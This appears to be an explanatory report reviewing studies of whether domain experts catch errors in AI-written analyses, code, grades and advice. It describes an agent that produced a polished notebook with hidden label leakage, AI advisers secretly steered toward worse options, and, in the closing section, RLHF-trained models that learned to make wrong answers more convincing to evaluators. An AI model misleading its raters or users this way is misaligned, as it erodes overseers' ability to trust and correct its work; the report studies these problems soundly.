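No published experiment appears to have varied both an AI's sycophancy and its users' domain expertise. An employer who assigns experts to check an AI's work can count on them to have fewer mistaken beliefs, but has little reason to assume that they will catch more of their own mistakes when the AI agrees with them. Experiments with planted errors don't settle this, because many of the catches came from people who already had the right answer.

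A direct test would record each person's first answer, then randomly assign them an AI that agrees with it, an AI that judges independently, or a second look without help. The last group matters because people sometimes correct themselves without advice. The experts would also need harder questions than the novices, so that both groups started with about the same number of mistakes. Otherwise the experts would finish with fewer mistakes only because they had started with fewer.

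## Do skilled programmers and data analysts find the faults in AI-written code?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that skilled people understand AI-written work better than novices do but miss many of the faults that running the code doesn't reveal. Being able to run code should make its faults easier to catch than those in a written diagnosis, but code can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. Few of the experiments compared how often experts and novices caught faults in the same code, and the one with the clearest figures found no sign that experience helped.

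### Predicting who will leave without knowing who left

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave their jobs. The task came from a real hiring assessment for data scientists. All participants used the same AI agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could write and run code by itself. They had to submit a notebook, a document that combines code, results and commentary. The data described employees' working habits but didn't record who had left. Participants were told this in the instructions and asked to deal with it.

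When Ma and colleagues gave the agent only these instructions, it produced a polished notebook with a serious fault called label leakage. The label is the outcome a model is supposed to predict, and leakage means the model is given information that reveals it. The agent invented the missing label from certain columns of the data, then used the same columns to predict it.

Suppose the agent assumes that anyone who works more than ten evening hours a week has left. It could just as easily have assumed that people who work few evenings have lost interest and left.

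| Employee | Evening hours per week | Label if long hours mean "left" | Label if short hours mean "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | Left | Stayed |
| B | 12 | Left | Stayed |
| C | 6 | Stayed | Left |
| D | 3 | Stayed | Left |

A model given the evening hours can learn either rule and score 100%, although the two rules disagree about every employee. Testing the model on new people, as analysts usually do, wouldn't expose the problem, because the same rule produced those people's labels too. The accuracy measures only how well the model reproduces the agent's assumption. In Ma and colleagues' trial runs it was around 90% or higher, which would impress anyone who didn't ask where the labels came from.

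An analyst could avoid the circularity by leaving out the columns that define the label, or by using earlier weeks' data to predict a label based on later weeks. They should also warn that the results mean little until real records of departures replace the invented ones.

Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts, including all five data scientists, based on participants' ratings of their own data-science experience. The 12 "novices" were designers, product managers and software engineers, most of them experienced in their own jobs.

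| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average understanding of their own work | 51% | 22% |
| Average validity of the notebook | 59% | 50% |
| Trained models with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| People who saw the circularity | 2 | 0 |
| Ran the whole analysis and showed example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |

The understanding score came from questions about what the model was, how the agent had built the label, which columns the model used, and whether participants knew about the missing label and the leakage. Validity measured how soundly the notebook handled those two problems.

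None of the 11 people whose models had leakage noticed it. The only two people who understood the circularity were data scientists. Two novices had models without leakage but showed no awareness of the issue, so a sound notebook doesn't prove that its author checked it.

The experts averaged 51%, but their scores varied widely. Three of the eight scored zero, so the other five averaged about 82%, while no novice scored above 60%. Ma and colleagues describe the low-scoring experts as very hands-off. One data scientist with over ten years in the job gave the work to three subagents, didn't look at what they were doing and ran out of time before reviewing the result. These experts may well have been able to spot the fault if they had looked more closely.

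### Why the novices finished more

Novices' notebooks were on average 14.6 percentage points more complete than experts', largely because novices left more of the work to the agent. Nine participants, six of them novices, began by pasting in the instructions, and their notebooks averaged 82% complete. Five others, four of them experts, explored the data and divided the problem into steps, and their notebooks averaged 18%.

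One designer sent only two messages, the first giving the instructions and the second asking whether the notebook met all the requirements. The notebook was 100% complete, but the designer scored zero on understanding. A data scientist with a perfect understanding score completed only 12.5% of the notebook. The time limit probably made this trade-off much harsher than it would be at work, since the original assessment gave job applicants several days.

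Asking the AI to check itself didn't solve the problem. Neither the designer's second message nor another novice's attempt to have agents criticise each other's work exposed the leakage. Even the language model that helped Ma and colleagues grade the notebooks sometimes missed it, although its instructions described the fault in detail. The human graders had to correct those scores.

Participants who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in their notebooks afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were no better. A manager who judged the work by its completeness or its author's confidence could easily have chosen one of the worst analyses.

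These results are suggestive at best, and Ma and colleagues present them as hypotheses to test. If one fewer expert had produced a model with leakage, the experts' rate would have fallen from 67% to 50%. The measure of expertise also included how often people used AI for data analysis, so it partly measured experience with AI. Experts tended to trust AI more, and only one participant was both expert and sceptical, so it is hard to separate the effects of expertise and trust.

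### Checking a finished analysis

After the main task, participants had another 30 minutes to improve a plan and criticise a notebook without AI. The plan and notebook addressed a new question, whether employees who used Copilot spent their time differently, and both contained planted defects.

| Planted defect | Found by (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Removed everyone who didn't use Copilot | 14 |
| Used only one measure of Copilot use | 12 |
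| Compared departments but not levels of seniority | 12 |
| Showed correlations to managers as a bar chart | 8 |
| Treated an arbitrary correlation as proof | 5 |
| Let the chart's scale exaggerate tiny differences | 3 |
| Described a cleaning step that the code didn't perform | 0 |
| Never reported that the correlations were close to zero | 0 |

Participants found about a third of the defects. They did best when the text itself contained something to object to, such as an analysis of Copilot use that left out the people needed for comparison. They did worst when they had to compare the text with the code or the results. The notebook's correlations were about −0.005, which is essentially no relationship, but its commentary explained only what a high or a negative correlation would mean, and all 20 participants missed this. The counts combine experts and novices, so we can't tell from them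 how much expertise helped.

Knowing the business behind the data may not be enough to find the faults either. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find shortcomings in eight analyses of a television maker's sales. The participants had no professional experience in programming or data science, so they read plain-language descriptions instead of code. Each task carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers would earn a bonus.

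No flaw was obvious to all ten. Most overlooked the AI's failure to consider seasonal demand when it explained peaks in sales, something a marketer would ordinarily think of. They also noticed explicit mistakes more often than missing steps. Virk and Liu suggest that people sometimes fail to apply basic knowledge of their field in a technical context.

The share of people who noticed one simple error varied with how the AI's answer was presented. The AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. When Virk and Liu gave other professionals an answer laid out in clear steps, eight of nine noticed. When each step also included two alternatives, only four of nine did, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and gave people more to read. The samples are tiny, but the result suggests that the way an AI presents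 its work can keep readers from noticing some errors they know enough to recognise.

### Judging short pieces of code

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) is the best source for a catch rate and a false alarm rate on the same task. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program has produced an acceptable result. Some developers hope that people can review a few AI-written assertions instead of reading a whole program, but this only works if reviewers can tell good assertions from bad ones.

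In the experiment, 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten assertions about short functions. They caught 49% of the wrong assertions and rejected 26% of the right ones, for a d′ of about 0.6. That is less than the 1.0 calculated earlier for the nurses and physicians who judged GPT-4's recommendations, though the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison. The programmers' confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 whether they were right or wrong.

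One function takes two lists and returns the numbers they have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the faulty assertion gave [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it recognised it as wrong. Neither of the two examples in the function's documentation has a repeated number in the first list, so running them wouldn't have helped, and a reviewer had to think of trying a repeated number.

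Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise, practice with assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. This may be because ordinary programming gives people little practice in this kind of logic. Most participants also had between one and ten years of experience, so the study provides little evidence about beginners or people with decades of practice. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Zi and colleagues in which entry-level students understood AI-generated code only 32% of the time. Beginners might find the task even harder, but the students in that study weren't given the same assertions.

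Explanations didn't help the programmers overall. Comments that left out part of what an assertion did made people less accurate than complete comments did, and more confident than they were with no comment. Programmers who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97. The programmers who caught the error may have found it by reading carefully, or they may have spent the extra time confirming a suspicion.

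Telling people that an AI wrote the code can make them look at it longer. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some falsely labelled as AI-generated. The reviewers looked at complex code up to 60% longer when it had the AI label, but their eye movements showed no sign of more thorough reading. Khojah and colleagues planted faults to make the task realistic but didn't score whether the reviewers found them, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

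AI can also review code, but its comments may draw an expert's attention to minor problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more low-severity issues, but didn't find more high-severity ones or save any time.

### Security flaws in code that works

Insecure code often does everything the user asked for, so a developer may see no reason to look for a fault. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. According to *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026), the 47 participants included students and professionals, and the assistant was an early OpenAI coding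 model. Participants who were sceptical and wrote precise prompts wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities.

*Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a less worrying early experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, in which AI suggestions led to only 10% more security bugs in C code. Both experiments compared people with and without AI, so they don't show how many flaws an expert would catch that a novice would miss.

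More recent work suggests that experienced developers often have security knowledge that they don't use until someone reminds them. Yardim and colleagues asked 80 freelance developers, with an average of nine years' experience, to write the part of a website that registers new users. Competent developers store only a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, so that someone who steals the database can't simply read the passwords.

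Of the 40 developers whose instructions didn't mention security, 32 first submitted code that stored passwords as plain text, compared with nine of the 40 whose instructions told them to store passwords securely. All 41 then received a reminder about security, and 35 sent in a new version. Of those 35, 24 scored at least five out of seven for security, so they either knew how to protect passwords or could find out.

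AI wasn't the whole cause of the neglect, since 34 of the 80 developers reported not using it, and earlier studies found the same problem before chatbots were common. The experiment also tested writing code rather than reviewing it. But developers who don't think about security when writing code probably won't think about it when accepting code from an AI.

A reminder is less useful to someone who doesn't know what secure code looks like. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave freelancers an assistant rigged to recommend MD5, an outdated hashing method that lets attackers test guesses very quickly. Of those warned that the AI's recommendation was insecure, 32% still accepted a weak implementation, believing it was safe. These developers had a reason to check and still didn't recognise the problem, whereas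 the plain-text submissions looked mostly like a failure to check.

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 professional engineers complete coding tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the engineers mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One recognised immediately that the AI's code trusted whatever user ID a visitor sent, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained and learned of a type of attack they hadn't considered.

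The second engineer made up for missing knowledge by asking a good question. The novices in Ma and colleagues' study failed to do this when they asked their agents for a review. Listing familiar kinds of attack may be easier for an AI than questioning an assumption underlying its whole analysis.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that specific security knowledge and prompting habits mattered more than years of experience. That may be true, but the engineers had only one to five years of experience, and two catches are too few to show a pattern. A security specialist with 20 years of practice might have done much better.

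### Faults that pass the tests

Programmers usually test code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. A failed test reveals an error even if nobody would have noticed it by reading the code, so testing should narrow the gap between novices and experts. Suppose a novice would notice 30% of an AI's faults by reading and an expert 60%. If tests catch 80% of the faults and each person notices their usual share of the rest, the novice catches 86% in total and the expert 92%. The expert still misses about half as many faults as the novice (8% against 14%), and the advantage could be larger if the faults that tests miss are the ones that require special knowledge.

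Many faults in AI-written code can escape ordinary tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI-generated code, describes BaxBench, a benchmark that runs real attacks against AI-written web applications. The attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that worked correctly. An ordinary test might check that a user can log in with the right password, but a security specialist also asks what an attacker could do without it.

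When two solutions both pass the tests, reviewers have to choose between them on other grounds, some unrelated to quality. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals pairs of AI-written repairs for real security flaws. Participants preferred repairs that clearly explained how they fixed the flaw, kept the program's existing functions and looked easy to install. After participants chose, the researchers told them that a human had written one repair and an AI the other, and some switched to the one labelled human. The experiment measured preferences rather than errors caught, but it suggests that reviewers can reject an AI's work because of its source without finding a fault in it.

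Developers can ask an AI to write the tests as well. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), another review, AI-written tests run and pass but are worse than human-written ones at detecting faults. If the AI has misunderstood what a program should do, its tests may well contain the same misunderstanding.

Some developers use a stricter check called program verification, in which software tries to prove that code meets a written specification. Even with this check, AI may not help the most experienced programmers. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), novices solved more debugging tasks with AI, while programmers with at least five years of experience did somewhat better without it. One possible reason is that novices had more to gain from the AI's suggestions and could use the verifier to reject bad ones.

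A proof only shows that code matches its specification, and someone has to know what the specification should be. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted errors that break the conventions of a particular field, such as applying one tax rate to a person's whole income when the law sets a different rate for each band. Another error made aircraft maintenance due only when a part had reached its limits on both flying hours and flights, when reaching either limit should have been enough.

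With limits of 500 hours and 300 flights, that code would let a part stay in service after 700 hours if it had made only 200 flights. A programmer who didn't know the rule would see nothing odd in the code, and it would pass any test based on the same misunderstanding. The experiment used AI reviewers rather than people, and they detected from none to all of the errors, depending on how obscure the convention was. For one interest-rate calculation, all five AI reviews raised a different issue and declared the faulty code correct.

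An aircraft engineer could turn the maintenance rule into a test that catches this error every time, but a programmer who has never heard of the rule has no reason to write one.

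## Why do experts follow AI advice they could have questioned?

Lack of knowledge explains only some of the errors that experts let through. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine knew that one warning message doesn't prove a fire, and most of the developers who stored passwords as plain text could protect them after a reminder. People who have the relevant knowledge may still not examine the output, may examine it and miss the problem, or may see the problem and accept the output anyway. Few experiments separate these failures, but some recent ones with data analysts and teachers come close to doing so.

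### Choices that analysts left to the agent

People who hand work to an AI agent generally assume that they still make the important decisions. In this view, which Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Usage data seem to support this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. But these figures don't measure how much the agent influenced the decisions people made.

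In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured that influence in a randomised trial. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, spent about an hour analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its farms. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it.

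The analysts each had to make four choices, each with two defensible answers. One was whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). If the service persuades farms to buy more fertiliser, and their harvests grow by 6% and their costs by 5%, yield per hectare rises by 6% but yield per dollar spent rises by only about 1%. The cooperative's board wanted an improvement of roughly 3% to 4%, so the first measure favours extending the service and the second favours ending it. A cooperative that is short of land might care more about yield per hectare, and one that is short of money might care more about yield per dollar.

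For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to argue for that option honestly, without distorting any data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips or the instructions. Competent judges often prefer the same option, so without the coin flips, agreement between an analyst and an agent would prove little.

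The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They therefore chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (86% against 14%). It is as if they followed the agent in 72% of the choices and decided the other 28% themselves, agreeing with the agent by chance in half of those.

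Analysts followed the agent partly because they didn't check its advice. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, reports that on 39% of the choices, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But that can't be the whole explanation. Analysts followed the agent on 86% of choices overall, so even if they followed it every time they did neither, they must also have followed it on about three quarters of the choices they did engage with.

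Having already taken a side didn't protect analysts much either. When the agent argued for the other side, 60% switched, compared with about 7% when it agreed with them, so few would have changed their minds without its arguments.

### Why the recommendation seemed less affected

A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent favoured extending the service or ending it. This changed the analysts' recommendations by only 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent's preference may also have made analysts more likely to recommend something that contradicted their own estimate, but that 23-point difference could easily be chance too (p = 0.110).

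The effect was probably smaller in part because the analysts had little left to decide by the time they made a recommendation. They already had an estimate of what the service achieved and a threshold to compare it with. An agent that kept arguing against a clear result would also have broken its instructions. The estimate of the effect is less precise because each analyst made only one recommendation, compared with four earlier choices.

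The 17 points also leave out most of the agent's influence on the recommendation. The fifth flip was independent of the other four, so the 17 points measure only what the agent's last piece of advice added. In the fertiliser example, an analyst who had accepted yield per hectare would probably recommend extending the service whatever the agent said next. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the first four flips alone, compared with the 61% they would have got right by always guessing the more common recommendation.

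### Anchoring on the first proposal

Anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, can happen with proposed methods as well as with numbers, such as the AI estimates that influenced the pathologists. People may refine a proposed method or dispute its details without asking what they would have done if nobody had suggested it.

The agent was in a good position to anchor the analysts' judgment. KIberblick reports that on 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and that many analysts probably had no view at that point. The agent also seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. Experts reviewing a proposal usually look for something wrong with it, and a defensible option will pass that check. To question it, the analyst has to think of the alternative unprompted.

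Anchoring is only part of the explanation, since many analysts who had already taken a side also followed the AI's advice. They may have been persuaded because they heard arguments for one option and none for the other.

Experts may not notice an anchor's effect on them. Estate agents with an average of seven to nine years of experience mostly denied that an asking price had influenced their valuations, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site.

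When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

This doesn't prove that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. Someone asked to explain why they measured yield per hectare would normally give the reason for using that measure, even if someone else had suggested it. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately. But a manager who read their explanations would have struggled to tell which choices they had thought through. The analysts' confidence wouldn't have helped the manager, because those who followed the agent on every choice were as sure of their recommendations as everyone else.

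### Did more expertise mean less deference?

None of this counts as missing an error, because neither option was wrong. Accepting a sensible suggestion saves time and does little harm when the alternative is no better. The trial measured deference, so it can't show how often experts catch errors.

People can also follow AI advice that secretly promotes a worse option. Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to consult AI advisers about everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had four options, including one the researchers had designed to be the best. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), advisers secretly instructed to promote an inferior option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points on financial problems and 20 on emotional ones. At least three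 quarters of participants still called these advisers helpful. However, the problems required no special expertise, so the experiment doesn't show whether experts would have resisted.

Herdağdelen's analysts had expertise in the methods but were new to the subject. An agricultural economist might have started with a firm view of how to measure farm productivity. Almost a third of the analysts also had at most two years of professional experience in analysis.

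*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a news article on the trial from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that neither research experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably predicted who would defer less. This is weaker evidence that expertise doesn't help than it may seem, because the trial had only 50 people and they went along with the agent 86% of the time, which left little variation for experience to explain. The trial also had no group of specialists in the subject, who might have been the most likely to disagree.

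IT之家 also gives a reason analysts might sensibly trust the agent. Serious flaws in methods or code appeared in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median analysis took 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. An analyst who sees an agent write better code than they could may extend that trust to choices that depend on the client's priorities, where the agent has no such advantage. Still, if these figures are right, most analysts would have done worse work without its help.

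People's own choices are not always better, either. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes Borjas and Breznau's reanalysis of work by many research teams on whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The researchers' beliefs about that question were a major reason their estimates differed, because those beliefs influenced choices such as which survey years to include. Adding an anti-immigration view to the instructions of two AI coding agents produced no detectable shift in their estimates.

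Relying on an agent might therefore remove some personal bias, but it could also lead everyone to make the same choices. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran their agent without telling it which side to take, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten teams used it and reached the same conclusion, their agreement would be weak evidence that the conclusion was right.

Skilled users may also have more to check. In Anthropic's usage data, a typical prompt from an expert led Claude to take 12 actions and write 3,200 words, compared with about five actions and 600 words for a novice. Claude rated users' expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether they corrected it, so the experts include people who were already checking its work. But people who delegate more at a time can end up checking less of it, as did some of the data scientists who delegated whole tasks in Ma and colleagues'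 study.

### Noticing a wrong score

We can more easily tell whether experts notice errors when the output has a right answer. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The participants first worked without help. In a second round, they saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores.

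The researchers altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points and analyzed 26 of these planted errors. They told the raters that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but did not mention the alterations.

Raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's sound scores. This gives a d′ of about 1.1, close to the 1.0 for the nurses and physicians who judged GPT-4's recommendations. The raters caught larger errors more often, flagging 29% of those that were off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. Because they had to respond to every score, most misses were probably failures to notice an error rather than failures to check. However, a rater could still mark "agree" without going back to the video.

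These people were experts in teaching, and the videos covered physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that required outside knowledge to recognise, so the 44% figure is weak evidence of how much subject knowledge helps.

In one of the videos, the narrator said that DNA replication happens in prophase I, an early stage of the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but it happens before the division begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the first round, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI identified the mistake. A biology teacher would have been much more likely to notice it than even a careful viewer without that knowledge.

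### Spotting an error without revising a score

Raters revised only 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted AI error and 17% after seeing a sound AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem in the AI's output without necessarily changing their own ratings.

Leaving a score alone was often the right response, because the raters had chosen their scores before seeing the AI's and could revise only their own. Raters who spotted an error in the AI's score could reject it by keeping their own.

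Because a rater's own score counted unless they changed it, doing nothing also protected raters who had missed the error. The 12 raters each saw all 26 planted errors, giving 312 ratings. They revised about 66 of these, and only about 11 (fewer than 4% of all ratings) moved towards the planted score and away from the reference answer. If the AI's score had counted unless a rater objected to it, 56% of the errors would have been accepted.

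Before seeing the AI's scores, though, the raters were off by an average of 0.87 points and agreed with one another only moderately. A rater who rightly rejected the AI's score could therefore still give a wrong one.

Sound advice reduced the average error to 0.73, but part of that improvement may have come from scoring the same videos twice. The improvement was also smaller, between 0.05 and 0.10 points, when Dong and colleagues compared the scores with reference answers that were independent of the AI.

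The experiment therefore doesn't show whether experts would overrule an AI whose answer will stand unless they intervene. The junior doctor in Holm and colleagues' example has to do that to avoid accepting an error, and so did the pilots with the false fire warning.

### Teachers who left part of an error in place

A grading experiment in Greece comes closer to testing this. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each of 1,339 teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The teachers had an average of about 20 years of experience. Some read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI had.

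Teachers had a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair grade without judging the answers themselves. In some exercises, four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, and in the rest, one was correct and the fair grade was 2. The table shows how far the teachers' own grades were from the fair grade, on average. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been off by three points.

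| Proposed grade | Fair grade | Distance when a "colleague" proposed it | Distance when an "AI" proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.94 | 1.82 |

When a proposed grade was three points too harsh, teachers removed slightly more than half of the error if the grade was labeled as a colleague's, and slightly less than half if it was labeled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points, or 22%, compared with the colleague label. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

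The label mattered less than the errors teachers made under either label. Even when they were told a colleague had proposed the grade, teachers were 1.4 to 1.9 points away from an answer they could have calculated. Anchoring on the 5 probably explains part of this. Some teachers may also have hesitated to overrule whoever had graded the exercise, or thought that a student with one correct answer deserved more than 2.

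Some teachers may also never have looked closely at the list. The only incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey, and no real student's grade depended on the answer. If so, some of the apparent failure to act came from not checking the list.

Teaching experience did not significantly change the effect of the AI label. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they give no reason to think that education or technical confidence protects people from deferring to AI.

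Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw a strict AI as competent. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades, and a sense that the grader was responsible for its decisions accounts for about 47%. (These add up to more than 100% because the researchers tested each explanation separately, and the two overlap.)

However, teachers rated the AI as *less* able than the colleague in both scenarios, so it is hard to see why they would defer to it more. But they gave these ratings after choosing a grade, and may have adjusted them to fit that choice. The raters in *EduPanel* likewise flagged undeserved criticism less often than undeserved praise (40% against 51%), so harshness may make an AI's judgment more convincing. That comparison is based on only 17 cases of undeserved criticism and nine of undeserved praise.

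### When experts give AI too little weight

The Greek teachers corrected the AI's harsh grades too little and treated its lenient grades much as they treated a colleague's, so knowing that a grade came from an AI didn't make them over-correct it. Other professionals do seem to undervalue AI, as the dermatologists did when they ignored most of its good advice.

DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) describes an experiment in which 372 Danish general practitioners judged the risk that a patient had a urinary tract infection. An AI's diagnosis persuaded them less than an equally informative rapid test. Weighting the two differently makes little sense if the doctors knew they were equivalent, and it would lead some of them to miss infections that the AI had correctly identified. But GPs have used rapid tests for years and have seen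 how often they are right. They have had much less chance to learn this about an AI, so their caution may reflect unfamiliarity more than a settled distrust of machines.

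## What does a model learn when its raters cannot see its errors?

Developers use human ratings to adjust how a model responds, and those ratings reflect only what the raters noticed. If a rater accepts a wrong answer during training, the model can become more likely to give that kind of answer to everyone, whereas a doctor who accepts a chatbot's wrong diagnosis may harm one patient. The raters' expertise can therefore affect which errors a model makes, as well as which ones people catch.

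### How ratings become rewards

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and to imitate example answers. Raters compare two or more of its answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. People can't rate every answer that training produces, so developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a score. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is

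P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Developers fit the reward model so that its scores best predict the raters' choices. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between an answer's correctness, a person's rating of it, and the score it gets from an automatic stand-in for that person. Training directly raises only the automatic score. It improves correctness to the extent that raters can tell right answers from wrong ones, because a wrong answer that looks right to them is rewarded as much as a right one.

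### Two raters and one polished wrong answer

Suppose a model can give either a plain, correct answer to a medical question or a polished, wrong one, and at first gives each half the time. Raters who notice the error choose the correct answer. Raters who miss it judge by presentation and choose the polished answer 80% of the time. If novices notice the error 30% of the time and experts notice it 60% of the time, novices prefer the wrong answer in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of comparisons and experts in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%.

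Turning the formula round, the wrong answer's lead in score is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the share of comparisons it wins. Developers usually also penalise the model for straying too far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, then once training has fully done its work

odds of the wrong answer = starting odds × e^(lead ÷ β)

With β = 1, the model would give the wrong answer exactly as often as raters preferred it. A weaker penalty exaggerates the raters' preference, as the last row of the table shows for β = 0.1.

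| | Novice raters | Expert raters |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | 30% | 60% |
| Prefer the wrong answer | 56% | 32% |
| Wrong answer's lead in score | +0.24 | −0.75 |
| Model gives the wrong answer after training | 92% | 0.05% |

The novices are only slightly less accurate than chance, yet they train the model to be wrong almost every time. The result depends mostly on whether raters prefer the wrong answer in more than half of comparisons, which in this example happens whenever they notice the error less than 37.5% of the time.

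Experts also miss subtler errors. If they noticed such an error only 20% of the time, they would prefer the wrong answer in 64% of comparisons, and training would encourage the error. They would also catch a smaller share of the model's errors as it improved, because training would remove the ones they could see. If they noticed half of the model's errors 60% of the time and the subtler half 20% of the time, they would catch 40% of all errors at first, but only 20% once the more noticeable ones had gone.

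Real reward models pick up general features that went with the raters' choices, such as length or a confident tone, rather than learning a separate score for every answer. If polished answers are usually right, a rater who can't check the content has good reason to favour polish, but the model being trained may then learn to polish its wrong answers too.

### An experiment with hurried evaluators

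Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for real people to catch. They trained small models, based on Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a difficult problem. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which.

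The reading task used two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. In the programming task, code earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | Change in share of all outputs approved |
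|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

After RLHF, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading set-up and 18.3 in programming. The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. In the first reading set-up, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all outputs after RLHF, which is worse than random guessing.

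After RLHF, the reading model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty code often passed. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

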